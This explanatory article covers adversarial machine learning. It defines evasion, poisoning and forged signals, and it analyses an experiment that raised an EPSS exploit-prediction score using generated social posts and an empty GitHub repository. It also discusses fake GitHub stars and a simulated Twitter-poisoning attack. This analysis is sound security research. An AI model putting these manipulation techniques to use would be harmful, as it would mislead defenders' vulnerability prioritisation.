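# How adversaries steer learned models, from vulnerability scores to language models

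## What it means to steer a learned model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A learned model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to past examples rather than written by a programmer. Organisations use such models to filter email, match faces to identity documents, flag malicious software and rank software flaws by urgency. In each of these uses, some inputs come from people who would profit from a wrong answer, such as a spammer who writes an email or a fraudster who presents a photograph.

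The claim that attackers can steer a learned model has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, an attacker can move the model's output by changing some input they control. This is easy to satisfy, because a model whose output never responded to its inputs would be useless, so anyone who can alter an input that affects the output can usually move it a little. In the strong form, the attacker can get the decision they want, and the result is worth the effort. This is much harder because it depends on facts outside the model, such as the score at which the model's user acts, what other checks are in place, how much work the attack takes and how much the attacker gains from success.

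### From features to a decision

A learned model takes in features, which are measurements of the thing being judged. For an email, these might be the number of links, the age of the sender's domain and the presence of certain words. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the known answers for past examples as closely as possible. In the simplest models, those numbers are weights, one for each feature, and the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A neural network repeats a similar operation through many layers. Both kinds of model usually output a score, which users often read as a probability.

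A score blocks nothing until someone chooses a threshold and decides what to do with scores on each side of it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate real ones to collect passwords. The system blocks or allows a page automatically when the detector's confidence score is clear, and sends the page to a human analyst when the score is uncertain. In July 2022 it handled hundreds of thousands of inputs and flagged 9,174 of them as uncertain. An attacker who shifts a page from "phishing" to "uncertain" avoids the automatic block but may gain nothing, because an analyst then inspects the page.

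Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, in which the models that classify content sit in the last of four layers. Earlier layers look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity. A response stage then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, set a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. A suspicious score from the fake-account detector may only lower the rate at which the account can post. An attacker can also succeed without disturbing the model. The same paper recounts an attack on the processing step that prepares images for an object-recognition model. The model correctly labelled the picture it received, but the preparation step had changed what the picture showed.

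### Evasion, poisoning and forged signals

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a finished model gives the wrong output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a low-technology case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of the identity service ID.me. Researchers have focused on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to make a model err where a person would not. They have studied altered images most.

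Poisoning means changing a model's training data to make the model learn the wrong behaviour. For instance, detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plant often retrain on sensor readings from normal operation, because the plant's behaviour drifts. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can prevent the detector from noticing the real attack later. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, which tends to show up in its ordinary performance figures. An attacker who wants a particular decision has more use for targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, or for a backdoor, which makes the model err whenever a trigger pattern appears.

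A forged signal is a fabricated piece of evidence that a model treats as genuine, such as an empty code repository labelled as an exploit for a software flaw. A 2024 experiment used forged signals on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a learned model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. These signals change the evidence about a flaw without changing the flaw itself. A forged signal works as evasion if it enters the features during scoring, and as poisoning if it enters the training data. Vassilev and colleagues don't list it separately in their index of attacks, but it deserves a name because fabricating evidence about a thing can be far easier than altering the thing.

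Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give an everyday example of a signal that is easy to produce. The number of books in the parents' home correlates with a child's success at school, so a school could in theory use it to select pupils. Parents who learned of this could then fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, since the parents break no rule and forge nothing. But the weakness is the same, because the signal is much easier to produce than the quality it stands for.

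The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, publishes the official American vocabulary for such attacks. The newest edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), is a draft numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. NIST published it on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December, so the wording may still change. The draft classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the focus in its announcement as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", which take actions as well as produce answers, and points to a new index of attacks on them.

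"SI" stands for "super intelligence" but does not indicate how capable the systems are. The wording comes from a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to use the term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The NIST definitions used here come from the final edition of March 2025, which the draft builds on.

### The attacker's problem

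A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and must pay. Apruzzese and colleagues list its usual elements as goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and argue that researchers should add cost. Most of this fits into one line:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} \left[\, u(f(x')) - c(x, x') \,\right]$$

Here x is the input if the attacker changes nothing, such as the original email or the face without the wig. A(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can produce starting from x. A blank email would pass most spam filters, but it sells nothing, so it can be left out of the set. Each candidate in the set is written x', f is the learned model, and f(x') is the model's output for that candidate. The function u converts the output into its value to the attacker, in money or whatever else they want. The cost of changing x to x' is c(x, x'), which includes labour,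 equipment, the risk of getting caught and any damage the change does to the attacker's own purpose. "Arg max" picks the candidate x* for which gain minus cost is largest. If x* is x itself, the attacker does best by leaving the input unchanged.

The formula generalises one from Hardt and colleagues, who treat classification as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" responds to it. Their classifier f outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and the Contestant picks the input y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so the Contestant changes the input only if the change costs less than 2. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this formulation as the basic definition of the problem.

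When a model's user acts on a threshold, the formula implies that some people would spend more to reach it than they would gain. Suppose a filter blocks every email that scores above 0.80, delivery is worth $5 to the sender, and each reduction of 0.01 in the score costs $0.40. A sender whose message scores 0.85 can reach the threshold for $2 and comes out $3 ahead. A sender whose message scores 0.95 would have to pay $6 and would lose $1. Lowering that score to 0.90 for $2 would demonstrate the weak form of the claim, but the filter would still block the email. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the general result that only people within a certain distance of the threshold gain by moving, and that they move exactly as far as the threshold. At the maximum distance, the cost of reaching the threshold equals the gain.

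Poisoning needs a small change to the formula. The input x stays fixed, and the attacker replaces the training data D with altered data D', so training produces a different model. The attacker then weighs the value of that model's output for x against the cost of changing D into D'.

The attacker's effort is the hardest term to measure. Researchers often count queries, the number of times the attacker consults the model, but this can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that each would evade seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score, and ranking them by queries doesn't rank them by effort. The winners, two specialists, used the fewest queries, 320, and made their last submission on day 42, though that date overstates their work because they deliberately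 waited to see how others did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, but these were automated and probably took little human effort.

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, the defender (the Jury) goes first and can choose a classifier with the Contestant's response in mind. How hard it is to find a good classifier depends on the cost function. If the cost of a change is a value for the end state minus a value for the starting state (or zero, if that difference is negative), an efficient algorithm can learn a classifier whose accuracy comes as close as desired to the best achievable under gaming. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and few computer scientists expect one. Hardt and colleagues also tested the approach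 on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly right. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little. Some changes would have defeated the spammers' purpose anyway, since a message that exists to spread a malicious link is useless without the link.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker must know f to solve the formula exactly, and attackers differ greatly in how much of it they know. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's architecture, settings and training data. They can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each feature would affect the output, and use them to find an effective change.

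An attacker who can only query the model submits inputs and observes the outputs. Scores are more informative than accept-or-reject labels, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques evade classifiers with either kind of feedback, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access has to guess, or train a substitute model, craft an attack on it and hope the attack transfers to the target. The 2025 NIST edition uses "black-box" for both attackers who can query and attackers who know nothing, and "gray-box" for partial knowledge. Distinguishing query access from no access is useful because many deployed systems give outsiders no usable answer.

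*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers have no access to the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, and that outsiders are not meant to query it. It rates simple changes made without gradients or queries as the most practical attacks. Facebook's defences also make it hard to learn from queries. They stop rapid repeated queries as automated behaviour, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught them.

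Secrecy is a limited defence, however. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the outcomes. Full-access tests are also useful for finding out how a system would fare in the worst case. But a successful full-access attack mostly supports the weak form of the claim, and it would be much better evidence for the strong form if someone with no access succeeded using a guess that takes little effort.

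### Three levels of evidence

A finding about an attack may show that the model's output moved, that a decision changed, or that harm followed, and authors and readers often confuse these three levels. Showing that the output moved requires only a difference between f(x) and f(x'). Showing that a decision changed also requires knowing where the threshold lay and what the model's user did, or would have done, on either side of it. Showing harm requires a loss to somebody and a reason to think that the loss would not have happened without the attack. The strong form of the claim that an adversary steered a model requires both a changed decision and an account of what the attacker needed to change it.

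Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences presented at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention economics.

Work on commercial products comes closer to real-world attacks. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported an evasion of a deep-learning detector for the traffic that carries commands to malware. But Vassilev and colleagues class this and several similar results as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

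In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts by real fraudsters to fool the identity checks it ran for state workforce agencies. They wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. The count shows only that many people thought the attack worth trying. The case of the man with the wigs is also evidence of a changed decision and of harm. According to prosecutors, the service accepted his fake licences, and those acceptances formed part of a US$2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. That sum is for the whole scheme, and it is unclear how much of it depended on the wigs.

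## The score that predicts which vulnerabilities will be exploited

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every publicly listed software flaw a new score each day. It is a good test of the strong form of the claim because outsiders can write some of the evidence it uses, and security teams often decide what to fix by comparing its scores with a threshold. In December 2024, a data scientist reported raising one score with generated social media posts and an empty file.

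Security teams rank flaws because they cannot fix them all. Each flaw in the public catalogue has an identifier that begins with "CVE", and practitioners call the flaws CVEs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports 25,068 new CVEs in 2022. It also cites research on hundreds of companies, in which the median share of open flaws fixed in a month was 15.5%.

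Many teams have prioritized fixes by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates from 0 to 10 how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. But attackers ignore many severe flaws. As the SANS Internet Storm Center pointed out in April 2026, an unexploited flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

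EPSS is meant to fill this gap. More than 170 practitioners and researchers develop it under the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. Empirical Security, a company co-founded by EPSS co-creator Jay Jacobs, now generates the scores.

### From recorded attacks to a daily score

The developers have published the most detail about version 3, which was in use at the time of the 2024 experiment. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on a record of which flaws attackers had tried to exploit, and when. Four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise) supplied the record from intrusion detection systems and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sources recorded 6.4 million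 pairs of a date and a CVE, covering 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs, or 6.4%.

The model then had to predict those attempts from 1,477 features of each CVE:

| Kind of feature | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | National Vulnerability Database (NVD) |
| Type of weakness | 188 | NVD |
| Keywords in the description | 147 | CVE list |
| References, in total and by type | 17 | CVE list and NVD |
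| Severity metrics | 15 | NVD |
| Security tools that can scan for the flaw | 4 | Four scanning tools |
| Published exploit code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
| Presence on lists of notable flaws | 3 | US government, Google, Trend Micro |
| Mentions on Twitter (now X) | 3 | Counts over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | CVE list |

Someone with only free GitHub and Twitter accounts could directly change four of these features: whether GitHub holds exploit code for the flaw, and the three counts of Twitter posts. Jacobs and colleagues excluded retweets from the counts but did not try to check what the posts said or remove automated ones. The other features mostly come from official databases or tools that other people maintain.

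Version 3 combines the features with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether exploit code exists and whether the flaw allows a remote attack, which ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors left by those before it. In the standard form of the method for yes-or-no outcomes, the model adds up the trees' numbers and converts the sum into a probability:

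$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here x is the list of features for one CVE, F₀ is a starting value, and hₘ(x) is tree m's output for that CVE. The learning rate η shrinks each correction so that no single tree dominates. The sum F(x) is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an attempt occurs to the chance that it doesn't. Jacobs and colleagues used 65 rounds of boosting, trees up to 20 questions deep and a learning rate of 0.11. In a tree, a question about Twitter posts might come only after one about the vendor or the type of weakness, so the same forged post can raise the score of one flaw and have no effect on another's.

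EPSS publishes a score and a percentile for each CVE. The score is the probability that the CVE will be exploited in the next 30 days, and the percentile is the share of all CVEs that score the same or lower. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* gives both as fractions between 0 and 1, but some sites convert the score to a percentage. GitHub (2024), for example, explains that a vulnerability with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile has a 90.534% chance of being exploited in that period and is more likely to be exploited than 95% of other vulnerabilities.

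Most CVEs have very low scores, so a CVE can have a high percentile and still be unlikely to be exploited. Under version 3, only 7.3% of CVEs scored 0.088 or higher, so one with an 8.8% chance of exploitation could rank above more than 90% of the others.

### How teams use the score

Jacobs and colleagues measure a patching rule by its coverage and its efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects for fixing. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers tried to exploit. In their December 2022 test, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more gave 82.1% coverage but required fixing 58.1% of all published CVEs. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.088 or more gave about the same coverage and required fixing 7.3% of CVEs.

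A higher threshold saves more work but misses more attacks. At 0.36, the threshold that best balanced efficiency and coverage, a team would fix 3.5% of CVEs, with 78.5% efficiency and 67.8% coverage. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a small organisation may prefer efficiency, while a large one may do more work to increase coverage. Thresholds therefore differ between organisations, and an attacker who wants to change a decision usually does not know them.

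### From 16 features to version 5

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used a weighted sum of 16 features to predict whether a vulnerability would be exploited in the first year after its publication. Version 2, released in 2022, used boosted trees with 1,164 features and predicted exploitation over 30 days, which fits many companies' monthly patching cycle. Version 3 followed in March 2023.

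Version 4 of EPSS added new evidence of exploitation, from malware activity and from security software on individual computers, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The new version also added data from hundreds of web sources that mention vulnerabilities, and dropped "a handful of sources that stopped updating", which the company doesn't name.

Empirical Security (2026) announced version 5 of EPSS on 13 May, and the new scores went live on 15 June. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from 4 May, a gain of 23%. The company that builds the model also ran this test. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The measure appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises efficiency and coverage across all possible thresholds. Jacobs and colleagues reported a higher figure,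 0.7795, for version 3, but they tested it on different flaws and different records of exploitation, so version 5 is not necessarily worse.

A separate classifier finds and categorises published exploit code before EPSS uses it, and Empirical Security says that this classifier identifies relevant repositories better in version 5. A classifier that examines the code could reject a forged signal such as an empty repository, which a check that the repository exists would miss. However, the announcement reports only the overall gain and no test on fake or empty repositories.

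### The Morphisec experiment

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes an attempt to steer EPSS. Ido Ikar is a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, and the article ends by advertising the company's exposure-management product. He picked CVE-2017-1235, a flaw in version 8.0 of IBM's messaging software WebSphere MQ that lets a logged-in user cut off part of a client application and possibly stop it working. He wanted a flaw with no exploit code on GitHub and few mentions on Twitter, so that he could see the effect of adding both.

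Ikar had ChatGPT write posts about the flaw and created a GitHub repository whose name presented it as an exploit, though it held one empty Python file. This could work because the exploit-code features in version 3 recorded only whether exploit code existed, regardless of its quality. He reports that the flaw's score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st percentile to the 51st. He concludes that attackers could mislead organisations that rely on EPSS, and advises those organisations to investigate any significant change in a score and to combine EPSS with other information.

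Ikar's figures must be percentages, although he calls the starting value of 0.1 a probability, which would mean a one-in-ten chance of exploitation. Under version 3, a probability of 0.1 would have put the flaw in the top 7.3% of CVEs, far above the 41st percentile he reports. By comparison, in April 2024 another flaw in IBM's messaging software had a score of 0.09% and was at about the 36th percentile, according to CVE Details' *Vulnerability Details : CVE-2017-1557*. The estimated chance of exploitation in Ikar's example therefore rose from 0.10% to 0.14%.

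The difference matters when a team uses a threshold to decide what to fix. Suppose it fixes every flaw that scores 10% or more. A flaw at 0.14% would need a score about 71 times higher to qualify, so the team would leave it unfixed both before and after the experiment. If 0.1 had been a probability, the flaw would have started at exactly 10%, and the team would have fixed it regardless of the experiment. In that case, the experiment would have changed the decision only for a team that fixed flaws scoring more than 10%.

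Log-odds better show how far the score still has to rise, because the trees' contributions add up on that scale. Going from 0.10% to 0.14% adds about 0.34 to the log-odds, while going from 0.10% to 10% adds about 4.7, or fourteen times as much. Ikar could not make up the difference with a second empty repository, because it would not change a feature that already registers the first. More posts could raise the Twitter counts, but the posts would drop out of even the longest count after 90 days.

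The change in percentile looks more impressive because so many CVEs have scores between 0.10% and 0.14%. A team that fixed everything above the median would have changed its decision about this flaw, but it would have to fix half of all published CVEs, close to the workload of the severity rule that EPSS was designed to improve on. The experiment shows at most that the model's output changed. Ikar doesn't report that any organisation changed its patching or that anyone suffered a loss.

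### Other explanations for the rise

Even that finding is uncertain, because Ikar had one target and no comparison group. He acknowledges that factors unrelated to his attack could have contributed, but argues that a coincidence was unlikely because the flaw's score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

The score's long stability before Ikar's experiment is weak evidence that the campaign caused the rise. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-1300*, a log of score changes for a flaw that was not part of the experiment, lists no change between 7 March 2023 and 17 December 2024. The score then rose from 0.12% to 0.16%, two days before Morphisec published Ikar's article. This flaw's score rose by the same 0.04 percentage points as the one in the experiment, after a similarly long stable period, without any campaign by Ikar.

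The scores of some other flaws also changed on the same day, but not all in the same direction. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-2234* shows a rise from 0.46% to 0.64%, and its *CVE-2017-12170* shows a fall from 0.16% to 0.14%. The scores in cvelogic's *CVE-2017-2235* and *CVE-2017-1207* did not change. If the score of Ikar's target also changed on 17 December, a change in the model's data could explain some or all of the rise. Subtracting the change in CVE-2017-1300 from the change in the target would leave no effect, while subtracting the change in CVE-2017-1207 would leave the full 0.04 points. Ikar could have estimated how much of the rise came from his signals by comparing the target with a larger group of similar flaws chosen in advance.

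The target's CVE record also changed during this period. CVEFeed's *CVE-2017-1235* shows that on 21 November 2024 someone maintaining the record added duplicates of its three existing references. The number of references was the most influential feature in version 3. It is unknown whether EPSS counted the duplicates, but if it did, the total rose from three to six for reasons unrelated to Ikar.

The same page lists two GitHub repositories linked to the flaw, one created on 12 July 2024 and the other on 9 November. Ikar says he chose a flaw with no exploit code on GitHub. If the November repository was his and the July one was someone else's, the exploit-code feature might already have been on before he started, and his repository could have contributed nothing to the score. But both may equally be his, or EPSS may have missed the earlier one.

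It is also unclear whether the posts ever reached the model. Version 3 was still running in December 2024, as *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) announced its successor on 17 March 2025. Version 3 was designed to count Twitter posts, but Twitter may have been among the sources that version 4 dropped because they had stopped updating. If that feed had already stopped by late 2024, the posts did nothing and any effect came from the repository. Ikar changed both signals together, so his result doesn't show whether the posts contributed. A better experiment would split the flaws into four groups that received posts only, a repository only, both or neither.

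The flaw's later scores show no clear lasting effect from the empty repository. In May 2026, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* still listed the repository, labelled "STUB", and gave the flaw a score of 0.60%. In June, shortly before version 5, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1235* had the same figure, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1236* gave 0.5% for a similar flaw in the same family of IBM software. The gap of 0.1 percentage points could come from the repository or from any other difference between the two flaws.

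Version 5 then changed the target's score much more than Ikar had. By 22 June 2026, OpenCVE's page *CVE-2017-1235* showed a score of 2.3%, nearly four times the earlier one. Most of the comparison flaws also rose when version 5 went live. CVE-2017-1300 went from 0.18% to 0.66%, also nearly fourfold, and CVE-2017-1207 from 0.05% to 0.32%. The target's rise therefore looks like part of a general recalibration.

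These movements make Ikar's advice to investigate significant changes harder to follow. CVE-2017-2234 jumped from 0.66% to 1.50% on 29 March 2025 and returned to 0.66% the next day. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a rise of 0.04 points would go off constantly for reasons unrelated to manipulation. A team could more usefully check the evidence behind a score when it crosses the threshold at which the team would act.

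### How much a published exploit counts

A forged repository is useful only to the extent that the signal it imitates affects the score. Jacobs and colleagues measured each feature's contribution with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs so that the contributions add up to the total. As a group, the features for published exploit code contributed most on average, which gives some support to Ikar's choice of target.

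But the sources in this group vary widely in quality. Metasploit is a widely used attack toolkit with working modules for particular flaws. In the month that Jacobs and colleagues tested, attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module, so a module is strong evidence. Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, supplied the most influential individual exploit-code feature. A GitHub repository is much easier to create, and 1,591 new exploits appeared on GitHub in 2022, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit.

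A published exploit is often not enough to produce a high score. In the same paper, Jacobs and colleagues found published exploit code for 24,133 CVEs, but just under 14,000 CVEs in total scored 0.088 or more. At least roughly 10,000 CVEs with exploit code therefore scored below 0.088. By the same reasoning, at least about 17,000 scored below 0.36. These counts include real exploits, so an empty file that passed for a genuine one would often leave a flaw below the threshold too.

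This calculation shows the scores of flaws that have exploits, but not how much those scores changed when the exploits appeared. A flaw's score may rise several-fold and still be below 1%. Measuring the typical rise would require scores for many flaws from before and after their exploits were published, along with scores for similar flaws that had no exploit. Without that comparison, we can conclude only that a public exploit by itself often fails to raise a flaw's score above a practical threshold.

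### Raising a score and lowering one

Ikar raised a score, which usually works against an attacker who plans to exploit the flaw, because a higher score encourages defenders to fix it sooner. Raising scores makes sense for an attacker who wants to waste defenders' time, but one flaw wastes very little. The attacker would have to raise the scores of many flaws above the thresholds that security teams use, and the flaws would have to be in software those teams run.

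An attacker who wants a flaw left unpatched needs a lower score. Forged signals are poorly suited to that because attackers can add evidence much more easily than they can remove it. The features that raise a dangerous flaw's score come largely from other people. An attacker can avoid publishing their own exploit, but cannot easily delete someone else's repository, remove a Metasploit module or take the flaw off the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

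Adding evidence does not always raise a score in a model built from decision trees. Some combination of features might lower it, and an attacker with full access to the model could search for one. Jacobs and colleagues published SHAP figures as absolute values, which show how strongly a feature affects the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. Neither they nor Ikar report a case in which an added signal lowered a score.

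The attacker could instead try to lower a flaw's rank by raising its competitors. For a flaw with score s among N published CVEs, the percentile is

$$P(s) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of CVEs that score } s \text{ or less}}{N}$$

Version 5 covers about 318,000 CVEs, so one percentile point corresponds to about 3,180 of them. To lower a flaw's percentile by one point without changing its score, an attacker would have to raise the scores of about 3,180 CVEs that score the same or lower, moving them above it.

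Moving a flaw up the rankings takes a larger score increase near the top than in the middle. Around the 41st percentile, scores are so close together that Ikar's flaw passed a tenth of the catalogue by gaining 0.04 percentage points, though few teams would have patched flaws in that region anyway. Scores near the top are much further apart. Under version 3, only 3.8% of CVEs scored between 8.8% and 36%. To lift an obscure flaw from 0.1% past one at 8.8%, an attacker would have to raise its score 88-fold, and would have to do the same for thousands of flaws to lower the higher-scoring flaw by one percentile point.

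The global figure can overstate the attacker's task when a team ranks only the flaws in its own systems. Suppose a team has 2,000 open flaws and fixes the 300 with the highest scores each month. An attacker who wanted the flaw ranked 290th left unfixed would need to raise only 11 others above it to push it to 301st. But the attacker would have to know which flaws the team has and where its cut-off falls, and would still need large increases for flaws far below the cut-off. If the team used a fixed probability threshold instead, raising other flaws' scores would not directly affect the decision, because the target flaw's own score would stay the same. It could matter indirectly if it put more flaws above the threshold than the team could fix.

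### The developers' own warnings

In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues wrote that malicious actors might poison or otherwise manipulate the data that EPSS takes from places such as GitHub and Twitter. Researchers had studied this problem in exploit prediction since 2015. Jacobs and colleagues had no evidence that anyone was manipulating EPSS's data, and they argued that its many separate sources would limit what an attacker could achieve. They left a detailed investigation for later work.

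Ikar's result is consistent with that argument. Even if his signals caused the entire rise, two of the easiest sources to forge produced a change far too small to matter at any threshold Jacobs and colleagues examined. But their defence has not been tested against a harder case, such as a campaign that forges several kinds of evidence for a flaw already close to a threshold, where a modest increase in the log-odds could change a decision.

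An attacker could in principle also poison the training data by staging exploitation attempts, which would add false examples to the records used for training. Detection systems record an attempt whether or not it could have succeeded, and Jacobs and colleagues say they cannot separate researchers' activity from malicious activity, though they believe researchers account for only a small part of the total. A few staged attempts would be a small fraction of the millions recorded, and their most direct effect would again be to make the chosen flaw look more dangerous.

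Jacobs and colleagues also warn that if enough defenders use EPSS to decide what to leave unpatched, attackers may start to choose flaws with low scores. Anyone can look up the scores, so this takes an attacker far less effort than changing them through forgery. But many flaws have low scores because they are hard to exploit or affect little-used products, which makes them less useful to attackers. The sensors would also detect heavy exploitation, which would inform later versions of the model. They might miss quiet use against a few targets, because they mostly watch internet-facing networks and recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature.

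In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers were choosing flaws this way. But attackers tried to exploit many low-scoring flaws anyway. Of the almost 8,000 CVEs for which sensors recorded exploitation attempts in December 2022, about 18%, or roughly 1,400, had scored below 0.088 at the start of the month. A team that patched only above that threshold would have left all of them unpatched, without anyone having to manipulate a score.

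## False exploits and invented vulnerabilities in the data

Ikar needed only free accounts to add posts and a repository to the evidence about one flaw. Other people write the rest of that evidence, and much of it reaches models and security teams before anyone checks it. In 2026, reviewers at one company rejected more than half of the supposed exploit repositories they examined on GitHub, and the CVE catalogue briefly listed dozens of flaws that did not exist. These cases show that false data gets in easily, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone adds it to change a score.

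### Who can write to each source

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, review the public sources that defenders use to rank flaws. The sources differ widely in who can add to them and in what happens before an addition counts:

| Source | Who can add to it | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X (formerly Twitter) | Anyone with an account | None in EPSS version 3 |
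| GitHub repositories, stars and forks | Anyone with an account | GitHub removes some malware and fake stars afterwards |
| Exploit-DB | Anyone who submits an exploit | Reviewers verify some entries |
| CVE records | 506 authorised issuers, some of which take reports from the public | Many issuers trust the person reporting |
| National Vulnerability Database | Staff of the standards agency NIST | Since April 2026, staff add detail only for priority flaws |
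| Honeypots and intrusion detectors | Anyone who sends them an attack | A detection rule must recognise the attack |
| US list of known exploited vulnerabilities | Staff of the cybersecurity agency CISA | Staff usually require credible evidence of exploitation |

Posts on X may no longer affect EPSS. X ended free access to its data in February 2023, and Akhoundali and colleagues believe EPSS has stopped using the counts. This makes it more likely that Ikar's posts never reached the model.

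GitHub, by contrast, has gained influence. Akhoundali and colleagues measure a flaw's popularity by the number of different users who have created, starred or forked a repository about it (a star is a public bookmark, and a fork is a copy):

$$\text{GPM}(c) = \left|\{\,u : u \text{ created, starred or forked a repository about } c\,\}\right|$$

Here c is the flaw, u is a user, and the bars mean "the number of". Each user adds at most 1, however many repositories they star. Version 5 of EPSS uses a modified form that adds up all stars, forks and watches without checking whether they come from different users. One account that stars and watches ten repositories about the same flaw would add 1 to the original metric and a combined 20 to the modified totals. Akhoundali and colleagues do not report how much these totals change an EPSS score, and version 5 also has a classifier that may exclude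 worthless repositories before their stars are counted.

GitHub stars are easy to fake. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) describe a repository that posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency, and they suspect that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. Akhoundali and colleagues call fake stars the worst case for their own metric, since someone could use them to inflate unimportant flaws and waste defenders' time. On recent data, the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed attacks was 12 users, so a dozen accounts could push a flaw over it. GitHub has begun to hide which users starred a repository, so outsiders may no longer be able to count each user once.

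### A detector built on Twitter posts

Well before EPSS existed, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015) measured the damage that false posts could do. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, they built a detector that used Twitter to identify flaws exploited in real attacks, then simulated attackers who tried to mislead it.

They collected posts from February 2014 to January 2015, of which 287,717 named a CVE. After they removed older flaws, 5,865 flaws remained. Signatures from the security company Symantec showed real attacks on only 77 of these, or 1.3%. The detector used 67 features of each flaw: 31 words in the posts (such as "exploit" and "patch"), 12 statistics about the posts and their authors, 7 severity measures and 17 facts from vulnerability databases. The detector was a linear support vector machine, which labels a flaw "exploited" if the weighted sum of its features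 crosses a boundary. Training sets the weights so that the boundary separates the two classes by the widest possible margin.

Sabottke and colleagues judged the detector mainly by its precision, the share of flaws it labelled "exploited" that attackers had exploited. The EPSS developers call this efficiency. With severity scores alone, precision never reached 9%, which means roughly ten false alarms for every correct one. With Twitter data, they could make precision several times higher, but the detector then missed more attacks. At a setting with 45% precision, it warned a median of two days before Symantec's signatures appeared.

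The simulated attackers could add posts but could not delete anyone else's. All of them corrupted both the training data and the data on which the finished detector made its predictions, but they differed in knowledge and resources:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows and controls | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Blabbering" | Knows nothing about the detector; posts random CVEs with random security words | Above 50%, even after 1 million posts |
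| "Word copycat" | Knows the features and the true answers; controls wording and the number of posts | Falls towards 30% |
| "Full copycat" | Also controls followers, friends and posting history, but not account age or verification | About 20% after more than 300,000 posts |

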